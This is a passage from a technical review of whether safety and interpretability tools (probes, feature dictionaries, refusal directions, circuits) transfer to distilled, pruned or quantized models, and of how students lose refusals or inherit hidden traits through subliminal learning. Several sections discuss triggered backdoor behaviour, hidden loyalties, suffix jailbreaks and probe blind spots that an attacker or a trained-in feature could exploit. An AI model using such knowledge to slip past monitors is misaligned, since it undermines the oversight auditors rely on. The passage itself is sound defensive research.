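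Accuracy alone cannot show that the mechanism moved, so the researchers ran three further tests on the smaller entity-tracking student, using new prompts.

| Test | Before training | Teacher's answers only | With paired heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CKA between paired heads | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| Attention to the right object, three pairs | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Rank correlation of causal effects, 34 pairs | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.55 |

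The loss rewarded CKA, so the rise in CKA mainly shows that the training worked. The rise was specific to the paired heads, since CKA with teacher heads outside the pairs stayed between 0.30 and 0.35. The other two tests are better evidence because the loss didn't include what they measure. To measure causal effects, the researchers replaced each head's activity with its activity from a scrambled prompt and recorded how much this hurt the model's ability to produce the right answer. After training on paired heads, the student heads with the largest effects were more often the ones paired with the teacher's most influential heads.

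A rank correlation of 0.55 is still far too low to indicate the same circuit. With 34 pairs, a rough 95% interval runs from 0.25 to 0.75. The test also covered only the circuit's final stage, in which heads fetch the object's name, not the earlier heads that locate the right box. The researchers didn't run the three tests on the theory-of-mind students.

A more basic limit for safety work is that someone has to find the teacher's circuit first. The student also needs a weak version of the ability already, or there would be no heads to pair with the teacher's. A developer could use the method to preserve a known refusal circuit. It can't help support a claim that the teacher has no hidden loyalty, because the student can't be trained to match a mechanism that the auditor did not find. The method also left most of the student's heads untouched, so it could not have removed an unwanted mechanism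 from them.

### Supervising attention at the teacher's decisions

The more recent *Characterize Then Distill* (Saha Roy, 2026) avoids pairing individual heads. Its teacher, Qwen3-14B, assigns diagnosis codes to hospital discharge summaries. The model writes a code such as N18.9 one character at a time, so each choice is a single token. For each kind of choice, ablation and patching identified the 40 most important of the teacher's 1,600 attention heads. The training method, MISTILL, trains the student to learn from the teacher's written reasoning and to match the combined attention of those heads at each choice.

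Saha Roy evaluated each student by finding its own 40 most important heads after training and copying their outputs into a run on another patient's summary. Recovery is the share of the original choice that this restores, where 1 means it restores as much as copying every head. For the choice between similar codes, recovery in a student from another model family (SmolLM3-3B) was 0.416 before training. Training on the text alone raised it to 0.476–0.532, and MISTILL raised it to 0.771. When Saha Roy supervised attention at random tokens instead, recovery fell to 0.304.

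Recovery measures how much of the student's decision a few attention heads account for, not whether they work the way the teacher's heads do. A second student, Qwen3-4B, reached a recovery of 0.872, higher than the teacher's 0.847. In SmolLM3-3B, supervising the 40 heads that most opposed the right choice raised recovery at least as much as supervising the 40 that most supported it. Saha Roy does not claim that MISTILL copies the teacher's algorithm.

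Another result is a warning for audits that rely on attention patterns. On summaries where human coders had marked the evidence for each code, the MISTILL student's heads attended to that evidence more than the heads of a student trained only on text. But deleting the evidence weakened the MISTILL student's decisions little or no more than it weakened the other student's. MISTILL training had changed where the heads attended much more than what the decisions depended on. It also had no detectable effect on coding accuracy when the two students were trained at the same numerical precision.

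Still, decisions concentrated in a few heads are easier to examine. This may help an auditor who plans to study the student directly, even if the student does not work like its teacher.

### Bridges between sparse and dense models

OpenAI researchers have used similar losses for a different purpose, to build a second model that helps explain the first. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The extracted circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary, dense models with the same loss, and the researchers could work out some of them by hand.

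A sparse model's circuit explains a dense model only if the two compute in similar ways, which training on the same task does not ensure. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained dense and sparse versions of one architecture to predict steps in short logical proofs. The connections in the dense and sparse circuits overlapped little, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The lists of important attention heads overlapped much more, but that overlap fell sharply when tied heads were ranked in random order. Auditors who compare circuits should therefore commit to a method before seeing the results.

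Gao and colleagues tied the models together with bridges. Before each attention and MLP layer, an encoder converts the dense model's activations to the sparse model's, and a decoder converts them back. The dense model stays fixed while training lowers four losses:

- the sparse model's ordinary next-token loss;
- the errors of the encoders and decoders in predicting the other model's activations;
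- the KL divergence from the dense model's output when a run starts in the dense model and finishes in the sparse one;
- the same divergence when a run starts in the sparse model and finishes in the dense one.

The bridges therefore use feature matching and stitching, each in both directions, at every layer. A researcher can change a channel's activation in the sparse circuit and use the decoder to make the corresponding change in the dense model.

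Gao and colleagues tried this on two tasks with a four-layer dense model. In the first, a channel in the sparse model recorded whether a string opened with a single or double quotation mark. Changing that channel sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing a double-quoted string with a single mark. In the second, a channel tracked whether a line of code should end in a colon. Changing it moved the dense model's prediction in the expected direction, but less strongly. Both effects on the dense model are causal, but the researchers picked the channels by hand and call the results preliminary.

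The circuit may also be a poor explanation of the sparse model itself. In *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main finding, that the circuits are smaller, and then tested the pruning method that extracts them. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed a nonsense task, predicting "is" after male names and "when" after female ones, with over 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", took about 10 nodes. In another test, many of the extracted circuits failed on a type of prompt that the full model usually got right. Drori mostly replaced removed activations with zeros, whereas Gao and colleagues used averages, which may give more faithful circuits. The criticism applies only to the pruning, but an explanation of the dense model needs the pruning to work as well as the sparse training and the bridges.

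The other obstacle is computing power. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much of it as dense models of similar ability. They suggest building a bridged sparse model for a narrow set of inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal, and using it in safety cases. A developer could also apply the bridge losses to an ordinary compressed student, which would avoid the extra computation that sparsity requires but would not make the student easier to understand.

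### What a developer could add to distillation

An auditor who wants findings about the teacher to apply to the student can ask for changes before distillation starts. The simplest change is to add a feature loss at the layers that safety tools read, with projections in both directions between teacher and student. The loss should stay on until training ends, and the data should include harmful requests, harmless requests, and requests that sound harmful but aren't, or the reverse. The developer should keep the projections and give them to the auditor, who can use them to adapt the teacher's probes to the student.

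The student could still carry a feature it never uses, so the developer could add swaps along particular directions. For refusal, the developer would take the component of the teacher's activation along its refusal direction from a harmful request and insert it into the teacher's run on a harmless one. The developer would then make the corresponding swap in the student and train it to respond as the teacher did. This loss would combine causal distillation with the partial swaps that Grant used to compare models. The training studies described above did not test it on refusal, so the auditor should treat it as an experiment.

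The results would be easier to judge with a control student that differs only in learning from outputs alone. The other training settings have to match closely. In Saha Roy's experiments, keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights during training raised the Qwen3-4B text-only student's score from 0.143 to 0.187, far more than the difference between that student and the MISTILL student at the same precision.

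Developers can also keep some prompts, directions and interventions out of training. Once a developer has optimised a student for high CKA or for a particular swap, a good score on that measure is weak evidence of broader similarity to the teacher. An auditor has much better reason to think the two models share a mechanism if the student also responds like its teacher to swaps it never trained on, in layers the loss did not cover.

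## Reusing probes, feature dictionaries and refusal directions on compressed models

An auditor with a working probe, feature dictionary or refusal direction for the original model can try it on the compressed one. In the experiments so far, 8-bit quantization has done little harm to these tools, while pruning has had mixed effects. Probes that detect harmful requests usually still work after distillation, but their alarm thresholds may no longer be suitable. Directions that steer a model's behaviour have been less reliable when researchers moved them between models.

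### Feature dictionaries after pruning and quantization

In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) used Wanda to remove half of the attention and MLP weights from GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of the activation it acts on, then removes the weights with the lowest scores. They tested three sparse autoencoders on each pruned model: one trained on the original model, the same autoencoder with some of its own weights pruned, and a new one trained on the pruned model. The table gives results for layer 12 of Gemma.

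| Measure | Original dictionary | Original, 25% pruned | Newly trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance explained, attention output | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Variance explained, MLP output | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Variance explained, residual stream | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| KL after replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction | 0.114 | 0.112 | 0.219 |

The new dictionary, trained on the pruned model, rebuilt the activations more accurately than the original, but substituting its reconstruction for the residual stream changed the model's predictions about twice as much. The original also did better on most tests of whether features keep related facts apart. One test edits the features for a Nobel laureate's country of birth and checks that other facts about the laureate stay the same. In the residual stream, the original scored 0.79 and the new one 0.63. A dictionary trained on the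 pruned model should do at least as well here as the original, so the new one may have been a weak comparison.

In tests by Gupte and colleagues, the old dictionary did about as well or better on most measures when it was left unpruned. An auditor therefore gains little by pruning it, which they suggest as a lower-compute alternative to training a new one. In GPT-2, removing up to 90% of the dictionary's weights raised the reconstruction error only slightly at two of the three sites, which suggests that this error is not a very sensitive test. The study also did not check whether each feature still responds to the same inputs, as it must for its label to be useful.

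*Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (Duan, 2026) measured how well dictionary features survive rounding. Duan ran the original model and a rounded version on the same tokens, passed both sets of activations through the original's dictionary, and correlated each feature's activations across the two versions. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

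| Bits per weight | Survived, Pythia-70M | Survived, Gemma-2-2B | Damaged, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | 0% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | 0% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | 0% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | 6% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | 55% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly half of Gemma's features fell below 0.9 but none fell below 0.5, so rounding degraded them without destroying them. Lowering the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.8 raised the share of Pythia's features that survived at 6 bits from 62% to 80%.

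Duan mainly argues that perplexity can hide this damage, since 7-bit rounding improved Gemma's perplexity while blurring 19% of its features. That comparison is shaky because the unrounded model's perplexity was unusually high for Gemma, at 459, or 46 in a second test with longer contexts. Whatever caused these high figures could also make rounding appear to help. Duan used plain rounding with one scale per output channel, so the 4-bit results are probably too pessimistic for the more careful methods developers often use.

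The original model's statistics predict which features will survive compression, so an auditor can check in advance whether a safety-relevant feature is fragile. In Gemma at 6 bits, only 5% of the features in the lowest quarter for peak activation survived, compared with 92% in the highest quarter. Pruning about 16% of the weights damaged largely the same features. Duan did not test whether blurring a feature changes the model's behaviour, and cites a pruning study by Borobia and co-workers in which a feature's survival did not reliably predict its causal importance.

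Blurring features may do more harm to behaviour that needs many of them at once. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) reports that small models under heavy quantization still write rare words they can no longer define. The paper suggests that one blurred feature may be enough to produce a word, while defining it takes many. This is a conjecture, because the study did not examine the models' internals.

### The refusal direction after pruning and quantization

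Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for refusal directions in two Llama chat models and their compressed versions. At each layer and at several token positions, they subtracted the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones to get a candidate direction. They then chose the candidate that best stopped refusals when removed and best caused them when added.

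The table compares each compressed model's direction with the original's. The last column gives the success rate of attacks that append a string of characters to a harmful request. These attacks succeeded 9% of the time on the uncompressed Llama-2 and 1% of the time on the uncompressed Llama-3. Wanda needs sample prompts to measure activations, and the researchers tried both general instructions and harmful requests that the model had refused.

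| Model and compression | Cosine with original direction | Same layer and token? | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, two quantization methods | 0.996 | Yes | – |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda, general prompts | 0.54 | No | 24% |
| Llama-2-7B, Wanda, refused prompts | 0.35 | No | 13% |
| Llama-2-7B, magnitude pruning | 0.34 | No | 35% |
| Llama-3-8B, two quantization methods | 0.990–0.994 | Yes | – |
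| Llama-3-8B, Wanda, general prompts | 0.90 | Yes | 13% |
| Llama-3-8B, Wanda, refused prompts | 0.73 | No | 4% |

Chhabra and Khalili showed that a single direction still controlled refusal in every compressed model they tested. They used a newly found direction for each model, so their result shows that an auditor can find a working direction again, but they did not test whether the old one still works. After quantization, the old and new directions are so similar that the old one very probably works too. But both are averages over many prompts, and averaging removes much of the rounding noise. A probe scores one prompt at a time, so the noise may affect it more.

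The low cosines after pruning are harder to interpret because the original Llama-2 direction came from the last token of the prompt, while the pruned models' directions in these cases came from four tokens earlier. Directions from different tokens could differ even within one model. The only pruned model whose direction came from the same layer and token as the original had a cosine of 0.90. A fairer comparison would use the same layer and token in both models, even if another candidate direction scored slightly higher.

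Chhabra and Khalili attribute the pruned models' weaker safety to the change in direction, but the table gives this explanation little support. In both Llama models, Wanda with general prompts kept the direction closer to the original than Wanda with refused prompts did, yet more attacks succeeded. Wanda preserved refusal better when the sample prompts were ones the model refuses, probably because it then kept more of the weights that refusal depends on.

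The researchers' proposed repair strengthens the original direction r in one layer of the pruned model. It changes each attention or MLP output matrix W to

W′ = W + α r rᵀ W

The repair multiplies the component of the matrix's output along r by 1 + α‖r‖² and leaves perpendicular components unchanged. It reduced most attack success rates, by up to 41% in relative terms, and had little effect on five ordinary benchmarks. It did not restore the original level of safety. Magnitude pruning had raised Llama-2's compliance with plain harmful requests from 16% to 60%, and the repair cut that rate by 20% in relative terms, to about 48%. Because the repair used the original model's direction, its partial success suggests that the direction still has some influence in the pruned model.

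Developers usually fine-tune a pruned model to restore its accuracy, which can also change its internals. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) separated the effects of pruning and fine-tuning in a vision transformer by fine-tuning an unpruned copy. Fine-tuning alone changed measures of neurons and autoencoder features about as much as pruning did. If a feature dictionary fails on a pruned and fine-tuned model, an auditor needs this kind of control to tell which step caused the failure.

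Zhang also extracted a circuit for each image class. In the original model, these circuits contained 15% of the model's components. After pruning 70% or 90% of the weights, they contained 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more. The original model's circuits helped to locate the damage from pruning. In a pruned model that had not been fine-tuned, restoring the removed weights inside a class's original circuit undid most of that class's losses, far more than restoring the same number of weights elsewhere. If language models behave similarly, an auditor could use the original model's refusal circuit to tell a developer which weights not to prune.

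### Probes on distilled students

When distillation consists only of fine-tuning, the student keeps its base model's layers and width, so an auditor can apply the base model's probe unchanged. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, did this with four Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on text generated by R1. The probes came from the students' base models, not from R1, so the experiment tests whether a probe still works after distillation but not whether it transfers from the teacher.

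Tsatsos trained the probes on 450 prompts in which harmful and harmless requests use the same alarming words. A question about killing a Python process, for example, is harmless. The probes' AUC, the chance that they score a random harmful request higher than a random harmless one, was 0.88 to 0.93 on the base models and changed by no more than 0.011 on the students.

Meanwhile, the direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one had turned by 30° to 35°. If the two classes were round clouds of equal size, a probe that is off by an angle θ would keep cos θ of their separation, or 82% to 86% here. The probe actually kept 88% to 98%, more than the angle alone would suggest, perhaps because some of the rotation was in directions that don't affect the probe's output.

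The alarm threshold carried over less well. On a second set of prompts, which sounded harmful but were benign, the probes wrongly flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled students. AUC on the second dataset changed much less. AUC depends only on how the scores rank, so adding the same amount to every score leaves it unchanged but pushes more prompts over the threshold.

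Probes and feature dictionaries seem more likely to transfer between models that share a base model. Tsatsos describes work by Monte MacDiarmid and co-workers, who trained models to misbehave when a trigger appeared. A direction that detected this in one model also worked on others with different hidden goals, but only if they shared a base model. A shared base model does not guarantee transfer, however. Connor Kissane and co-workers found that a dictionary from the base version of Mistral-7B worked almost as well on the chat version as one trained on the chat version itself, while a dictionary from the Gemma 2B base model reconstructed the chat model's activations poorly.

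### Moving tools through a learned map

If the student has a different width or a different base model, the auditor needs to translate the tool. The earlier translation with a matrix A and its inverse doesn't work between different widths, because no inverse exists. The auditor instead fits two maps, M from teacher to student and N from student to teacher. A steering direction r becomes Mr in the student. For a probe w, N first translates the student's activation h into the teacher's space:

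w·(Nh) = (Nᵀw)·h

The student's version of the probe is therefore Nᵀw. A dictionary needs both maps, one to translate the activation before encoding and one to translate the reconstruction back.

Chen and colleagues moved dictionaries from small models to larger ones in this way. In the Gemma pair, the translated dictionary left as much as 42% of the variance unexplained. Some of this loss was unavoidable because a dictionary translated through a narrower space can cover only as many dimensions as that space has. In the Pythia pair, starting from the translated dictionary reduced the computing needed to train a good new one by 30% to 50%. Moving from a wide teacher to a narrow student avoids the dimension limit. But N keeps only the parts of the student's activations that help predict the teacher's, so the translated dictionary would miss features that only the student has.

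Probes have transferred better than feature dictionaries, at least when the probes detect a property of the input. Alpman and Altun (2026), in *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, transferred probes between six models from four families, using rotations fitted on 600 ordinary sentences. A transferred probe detected unsafe prompts with an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.98 for one trained on the receiving model.

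Probes for sycophancy, which predict whether a model will change its answer to agree with the user, transferred less well. AUC fell from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic-regression probes and from 0.78 to 0.71 for simpler probes based on the difference between class averages. One cause was that the teacher and student gave in on different prompts. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.26, where 1 is perfect. This limits how well a teacher's probe can predict when the student will give in. Deception, like sycophancy, is something a model does, so a deception probe may transfer more like the sycophancy probe than the one for unsafe prompts. Neither Alpman and Altun nor Tsatsos tested this.

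More flexible maps predicted the receiving model's activations more accurately than rotations did, but probes translated with them performed worse. Alpman and Altun explain that these maps distort the probe by shrinking some directions more than others, which rotations do not do. Auditors should therefore choose the map whose translated probe performs best on labelled examples, even if another map fits the activations better.

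### Reading a concept and controlling behaviour

The best direction for detecting a concept is often a poor one for changing behaviour. Suppose harmful requests shift two coordinates of the activation by the same amount, so the difference between the class averages is (1, 1). If the first coordinate has ten times the variance of the second within each class, the best linear probe points along (0.1, 1), because it gives the noisier coordinate less weight. But if refusal depends on the first coordinate in later layers, moving the activation along the probe's direction will have little effect.

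Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, found this pattern in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text equally. For truthfulness, the best probe direction changed the models' preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did. For sentiment, the best probe direction steered about as well as the difference between averages.

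Sadeghi and Becker then translated probes and steering directions between the models. Translated probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the receiving model's own probes, and translated steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect of its own steering directions. Steering directions kept a smaller share than probes in 11 of 12 comparisons, but nine of the 12 were inconclusive by criteria fixed in advance, mostly because steering neither clearly worked nor clearly failed.

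Even the probe figures may be too low for a monitor. If the student's own probe has an AUC of 0.97 and the translated probe keeps 85% of the margin above chance (0.5), the translated probe's AUC is 0.90. Assuming that scores in both classes are normally distributed with equal variance, the translated probe would catch 30% of harmful requests at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 63% for the student's own probe.

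Part of the steering loss may come from the maps, which Sadeghi and Becker fitted on neutral text. The maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. When Armstrong and colleagues included harmful instructions in the fitting data, their translated refusal directions worked as well as the receiving models' own. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) also reports successfully steering larger models with vectors from smaller ones. Its hypothesis assumes that the two models share a tokenizer and training data, which many teachers and students do not. Chen and colleagues had mixed results even within one model family. Most of their vectors for changing the language of Gemma's responses either transferred almost completely or failed.

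An auditor with labelled examples may not need the map. In Alpman and Altun's tests, a translated probe did about as well as a new one trained on 4 to 57 labelled examples from the receiving model, depending on the task. Training a new probe also helps explain why an old one fails. If the new probe works, the student represents the concept differently. If it fails too, the probed layer may have lost the concept, as happened with the bird attribute in students trained on KL divergence.

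### Re-validating a probe on the student

Suppose an auditor moves a harm probe to a student, fixes its threshold, and runs it on 300 independent harmful requests that played no part in fitting the probe, the map or the threshold. The probe flags all 300. If its true miss rate were p, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is therefore about 1%. With no misses in n cases, the bound is roughly 3/n, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases without a miss. One miss in 300 cases would raise the bound to 1.6%.

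The bound holds only if the requests are independent. If the auditor wrote 30 requests and reworded each one ten times, the probe might catch or miss all ten versions of a request together. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 30 and the bound is 9.5%.

False alarms need a separate test on harmless requests. Even with no false alarms in 300 requests, the true rate could still be 1%. These requests should resemble those the student receives in real use. Alpman and Altun found that a threshold set on harmless prompts from another dataset produced too many false alarms on safe prompts that contained alarming words.

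The 1% bound applies only to requests like the 300 that the auditor tested, and an attacker will look for different ones. When Alpman and Altun let an attacker try up to 20 altered suffixes per prompt, a translated probe caught 50% of attacks at a 1% false alarm rate, compared with 83% for a probe trained on the receiving model.

The bound also does not cover new features that the student may have formed during distillation. A linear probe measures activity along one direction, so a new feature at right angles to that direction does not affect its score, however active the feature is. Suppose the student learned from the distillation data to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears. Requests with the phrase look harmless, so the probe may correctly score them as harmless while the student writes the insecure code. A test set of harmful requests would not include them. Even if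 one test request in 10,000 contained the phrase, the chance of finding it among the 300 would be only 3%.

To look for such features, the auditor has to examine the student's own activations, for example by training a new dictionary on them or a crosscoder on both models' activations. The training text needs to be varied, because neither tool is likely to learn a feature that almost never activates.

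## Refusals and hidden traits after distillation

A student can be less safe than its teacher because the teacher's safeguards did not transfer, or because the student lost safeguards of its own. Many students start as chat models that already refuse harmful requests. To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to test the teacher, and the student before and after distillation. Suppose the teacher complies with 3% of harmful requests. If the student's compliance rate goes from 40% to 35%, the teacher's safeguards have mostly failed to transfer. If it goes from 5% to 20%, the student has lost safeguards it already had. Students can also pick up unwanted traits from training data that contains no mention of them.

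### Refusals lost in ordinary distillation

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, measured how much safety a student model loses when it is distilled on harmless data. They distilled three small chat models from larger ones in the same families, using about 15,000 everyday instructions with reference answers. The training loss gave equal weight to the reference answers and the KL divergence from the teacher.

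The researchers also varied the prompt template, the format that wraps a request before the model reads it. They used either a chat template, which adds special tokens to mark each speaker's turn, or plain text. They tested every student with the chat template, which is how developers normally run these models. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded on two test sets.

| Student and test | Before distillation | Distilled on plain text | Distilled with chat template |
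|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

The chat template did more damage in every row but also produced better answers to ordinary instructions. Some of the damage would have happened without a teacher. When the researchers fine-tuned the students with the chat template on the reference answers alone, the HarmBench figures were 22.5% for Llama, 13.3% for Gemma and 31.9% for Qwen. Training on the instructions therefore explains all of Qwen's loss on that test, but the teacher's probabilities seem to have made Llama and Gemma worse.

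The combination of teacher and student templates seems to matter more than the student's template alone. Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their own follow-up only weakly supports this. When the student used the chat template and the teacher used plain text, the success rates for Llama and Gemma rose by only 1 to 2 percentage points. Gemma's 35-point rise on SORRY-Bench appeared only when both models used the chat template.

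Inside the students, distillation with the chat template also turned the refusal direction away from its original position and made harmful and harmless prompts harder to separate. Distillation on plain text largely preserved the direction and the separation.

### Distilled reasoning models

Developers often use distillation to teach a model to reason step by step. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of making reasoning models: supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning, reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger reasoning model. They compared each reasoning model with an instruction-tuned model of the same family and size, then averaged the results for each method. All figures are percentages.

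| Measure | Instruction-tuned | Fine-tuned on reasoning | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity score, neutral instructions | 17.7 | 41.9 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped answers, neutral instructions | 4.9 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| Correct moral judgements | 59.1 | 25.7 | 52.5 |
| Refusals to judge harmless moral questions | 0.5 | 82.7 | 32.0 |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5 | 77.4 | 8.2 |
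| Personal data leaked, after examples of refusing | 22.4 | 82.7 | 5.1 |
| Personal data leaked, after examples of disclosing | 96.5 | 88.2 | 49.7 |

Distillation was the best method for privacy and kept toxicity close to the baseline. But distilled models gave stereotyped answers twice as often, and they more often answered questions about events they could not have known about. They also refused many harmless moral questions. On a separate set of adversarial harmful prompts, the safety score fell from 80% for instruction-tuned models to 20% for distilled ones.

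These comparisons do not show that the students became less safe during distillation, because the baseline was not always the model the student was built from. For example, DeepSeek built its 1.5-billion-parameter student from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but Kini and colleagues compared it with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The student may never have had the safety training that the Instruct model had.

Kini and colleagues suggest using the KL divergence between a reasoning model and its baseline as a warning sign. It can show that behaviour has changed, but not whether the change is harmful. For the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, the divergence was about 27 on harmless moral questions and 357 on the toxicity prompts with neutral instructions. Yet on average, distillation hardly raised toxicity but greatly increased refusals of moral questions.

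### Distilling safety on purpose

A developer could try to avoid these losses by distilling the refusals themselves. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, with OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher. They collected its responses to about 28,000 unsafe prompts in ten languages and fine-tuned three chat models on them. They tested these students on 3,150 other prompts, also in ten languages. The teacher gave unsafe answers to 3.1% of the test prompts.

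| Student | Unsafe answers before | Unsafe answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% |

The rise was statistically significant over repeated runs for the other two students, but not for Llama. Those two students did not acquire the teacher's safety and lost some of their own. All three students became worse at school maths problems, by about 5 to 8 percentage points.

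Zhang and colleagues attribute part of the damage to the teacher's more nuanced responses. An automated judge classed 57% of o1-mini's responses as simple refusals and 33% as "boundary" cases, such as careful discussions of sensitive history. Removing the boundary cases from the training data reduced the damage or reversed it, depending on the student. Boundary responses don't show the student how o1-mini determined that the answer was safe.

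Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, had more success. Their teacher, SafeLM-1.7B, learned safety during pretraining from web text that its developers had rewritten to be safer. The main student was SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary model of the same size. The researchers also trained every student on a standard set of instruction and safety examples. They measured how often harmful requests succeeded before and after fine-tuning each model on harmless maths problems.

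| Model | Before maths training | After maths training | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher with standard safety training | 0.2% | 0.8% | 27.4% |
| Student with standard safety training only | 2.6% | 14.2% | 48.0% |
| Student distilled off-policy | 0.3% | 15.5% | 46.5% |
| Student distilled on-policy | 0.2% | 5.2% | 48.2% |

The two distilled students looked equally safe at first, so a test before release would not have told them apart. But after the maths training, the off-policy student was slightly less safe than the student with standard safety training only, while the on-policy student was much safer than both. With on-policy distillation, the teacher can correct unsafe text that only the student would write. The two methods also used different directions of the KL divergence, which may explain part of the gap.

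The choice of teacher also mattered. When the teacher had learned safety only after pretraining, the rate for its on-policy distilled student rose from 1.8% to 15.8%. Larger Llama students from a different model family also benefited from SafeLM, but less. After the maths training, harmful requests succeeded 11.6% and 11.9% of the time, compared with 18.7% and 16.7% for the same models with only standard safety training. No student was as robust as the teacher, and the advantage disappeared when the later training data contained many harmful examples.

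### Subliminal learning

In the experiments so far, the training data at least resembled the behaviour that changed. Alex Cloud and co-workers found that a student can also acquire a trait from data that have nothing to do with it, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Instruct a teacher to love a certain animal, such as cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
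2. Discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining numbers, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask this student for its favourite animal.

The student names the teacher's animal more often than before. In a second experiment, Cloud and co-workers used teachers that gave malicious answers, and their students became more likely to give unethical or dangerous answers. The researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911. According to Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspected that the filter had missed some meaningful references. Cloud replied that even the model that wrote the numbers could not identify which ones were associated with a trait.

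The effect appeared when the teacher and student came from the same base model, but not when the teacher was GPT-4.1 and the student was a Qwen model.

### Why shared starting weights help

Cloud and co-workers also proved a theorem about students and teachers with the same starting weights. As *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) summarises it, one small training step towards the teacher's outputs, on any input, moves the student's weights towards the teacher's or at right angles to that direction, but never away. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) begins a longer analysis from the same single-step case.

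The argument is short when the loss is half the squared difference between the outputs. Let Δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, at the shared starting point. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. A gradient step of size η changes the student's weights by

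Δ′ = η JᵀJΔ

and the dot product of the two changes is

Δ·Δ′ = η ‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

This is zero only if the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs for that input. If the teacher's change was a small gradient step that made "owl" a more likely answer, the student's step also makes "owl" more likely, or at least no less likely, even if the input does not mention owls.

For example, suppose a model has only two weights, a and b. Its score for a certain number is a + b, and its score for "owl" is b. Training raises the teacher's b by 0.1, which raises both scores by 0.1. A student with the same starting weights then learns to match only the number score. Gradient descent divides the change equally, so a and b each rise by 0.05, and the student's "owl" score rises by half as much as the teacher's did. If another student's number score is a − b, with the same starting value, gradient descent raises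 a and lowers b to match the teacher, which makes "owl" less likely. Training on the numbers passes on the teacher's preference for owls only if the student's number and "owl" scores are related in the same way as the teacher's.

*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only the student's first step and does not guarantee that later steps stay aligned once the teacher has moved far from the starting point. Brockers and colleagues cite later work in which the alignment stayed positive over many steps. The theorem also gives no minimum for the amount of transfer, which could be too small to notice.

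The theorem does not cover most compressed students, because a smaller model cannot have all the same starting weights as a larger one. It applies more directly when a developer distils a fine-tuned version of a model into another copy of the same base model. A student built from copies of the teacher's trained layers, as DistilGPT-2 probably was, could have one of the teacher's traits before distillation begins.

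### Disputes over when it happens

Work published in 2026 disagrees about which conditions subliminal learning needs. One dispute concerns LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes each weight matrix W₀ and trains a small correction:

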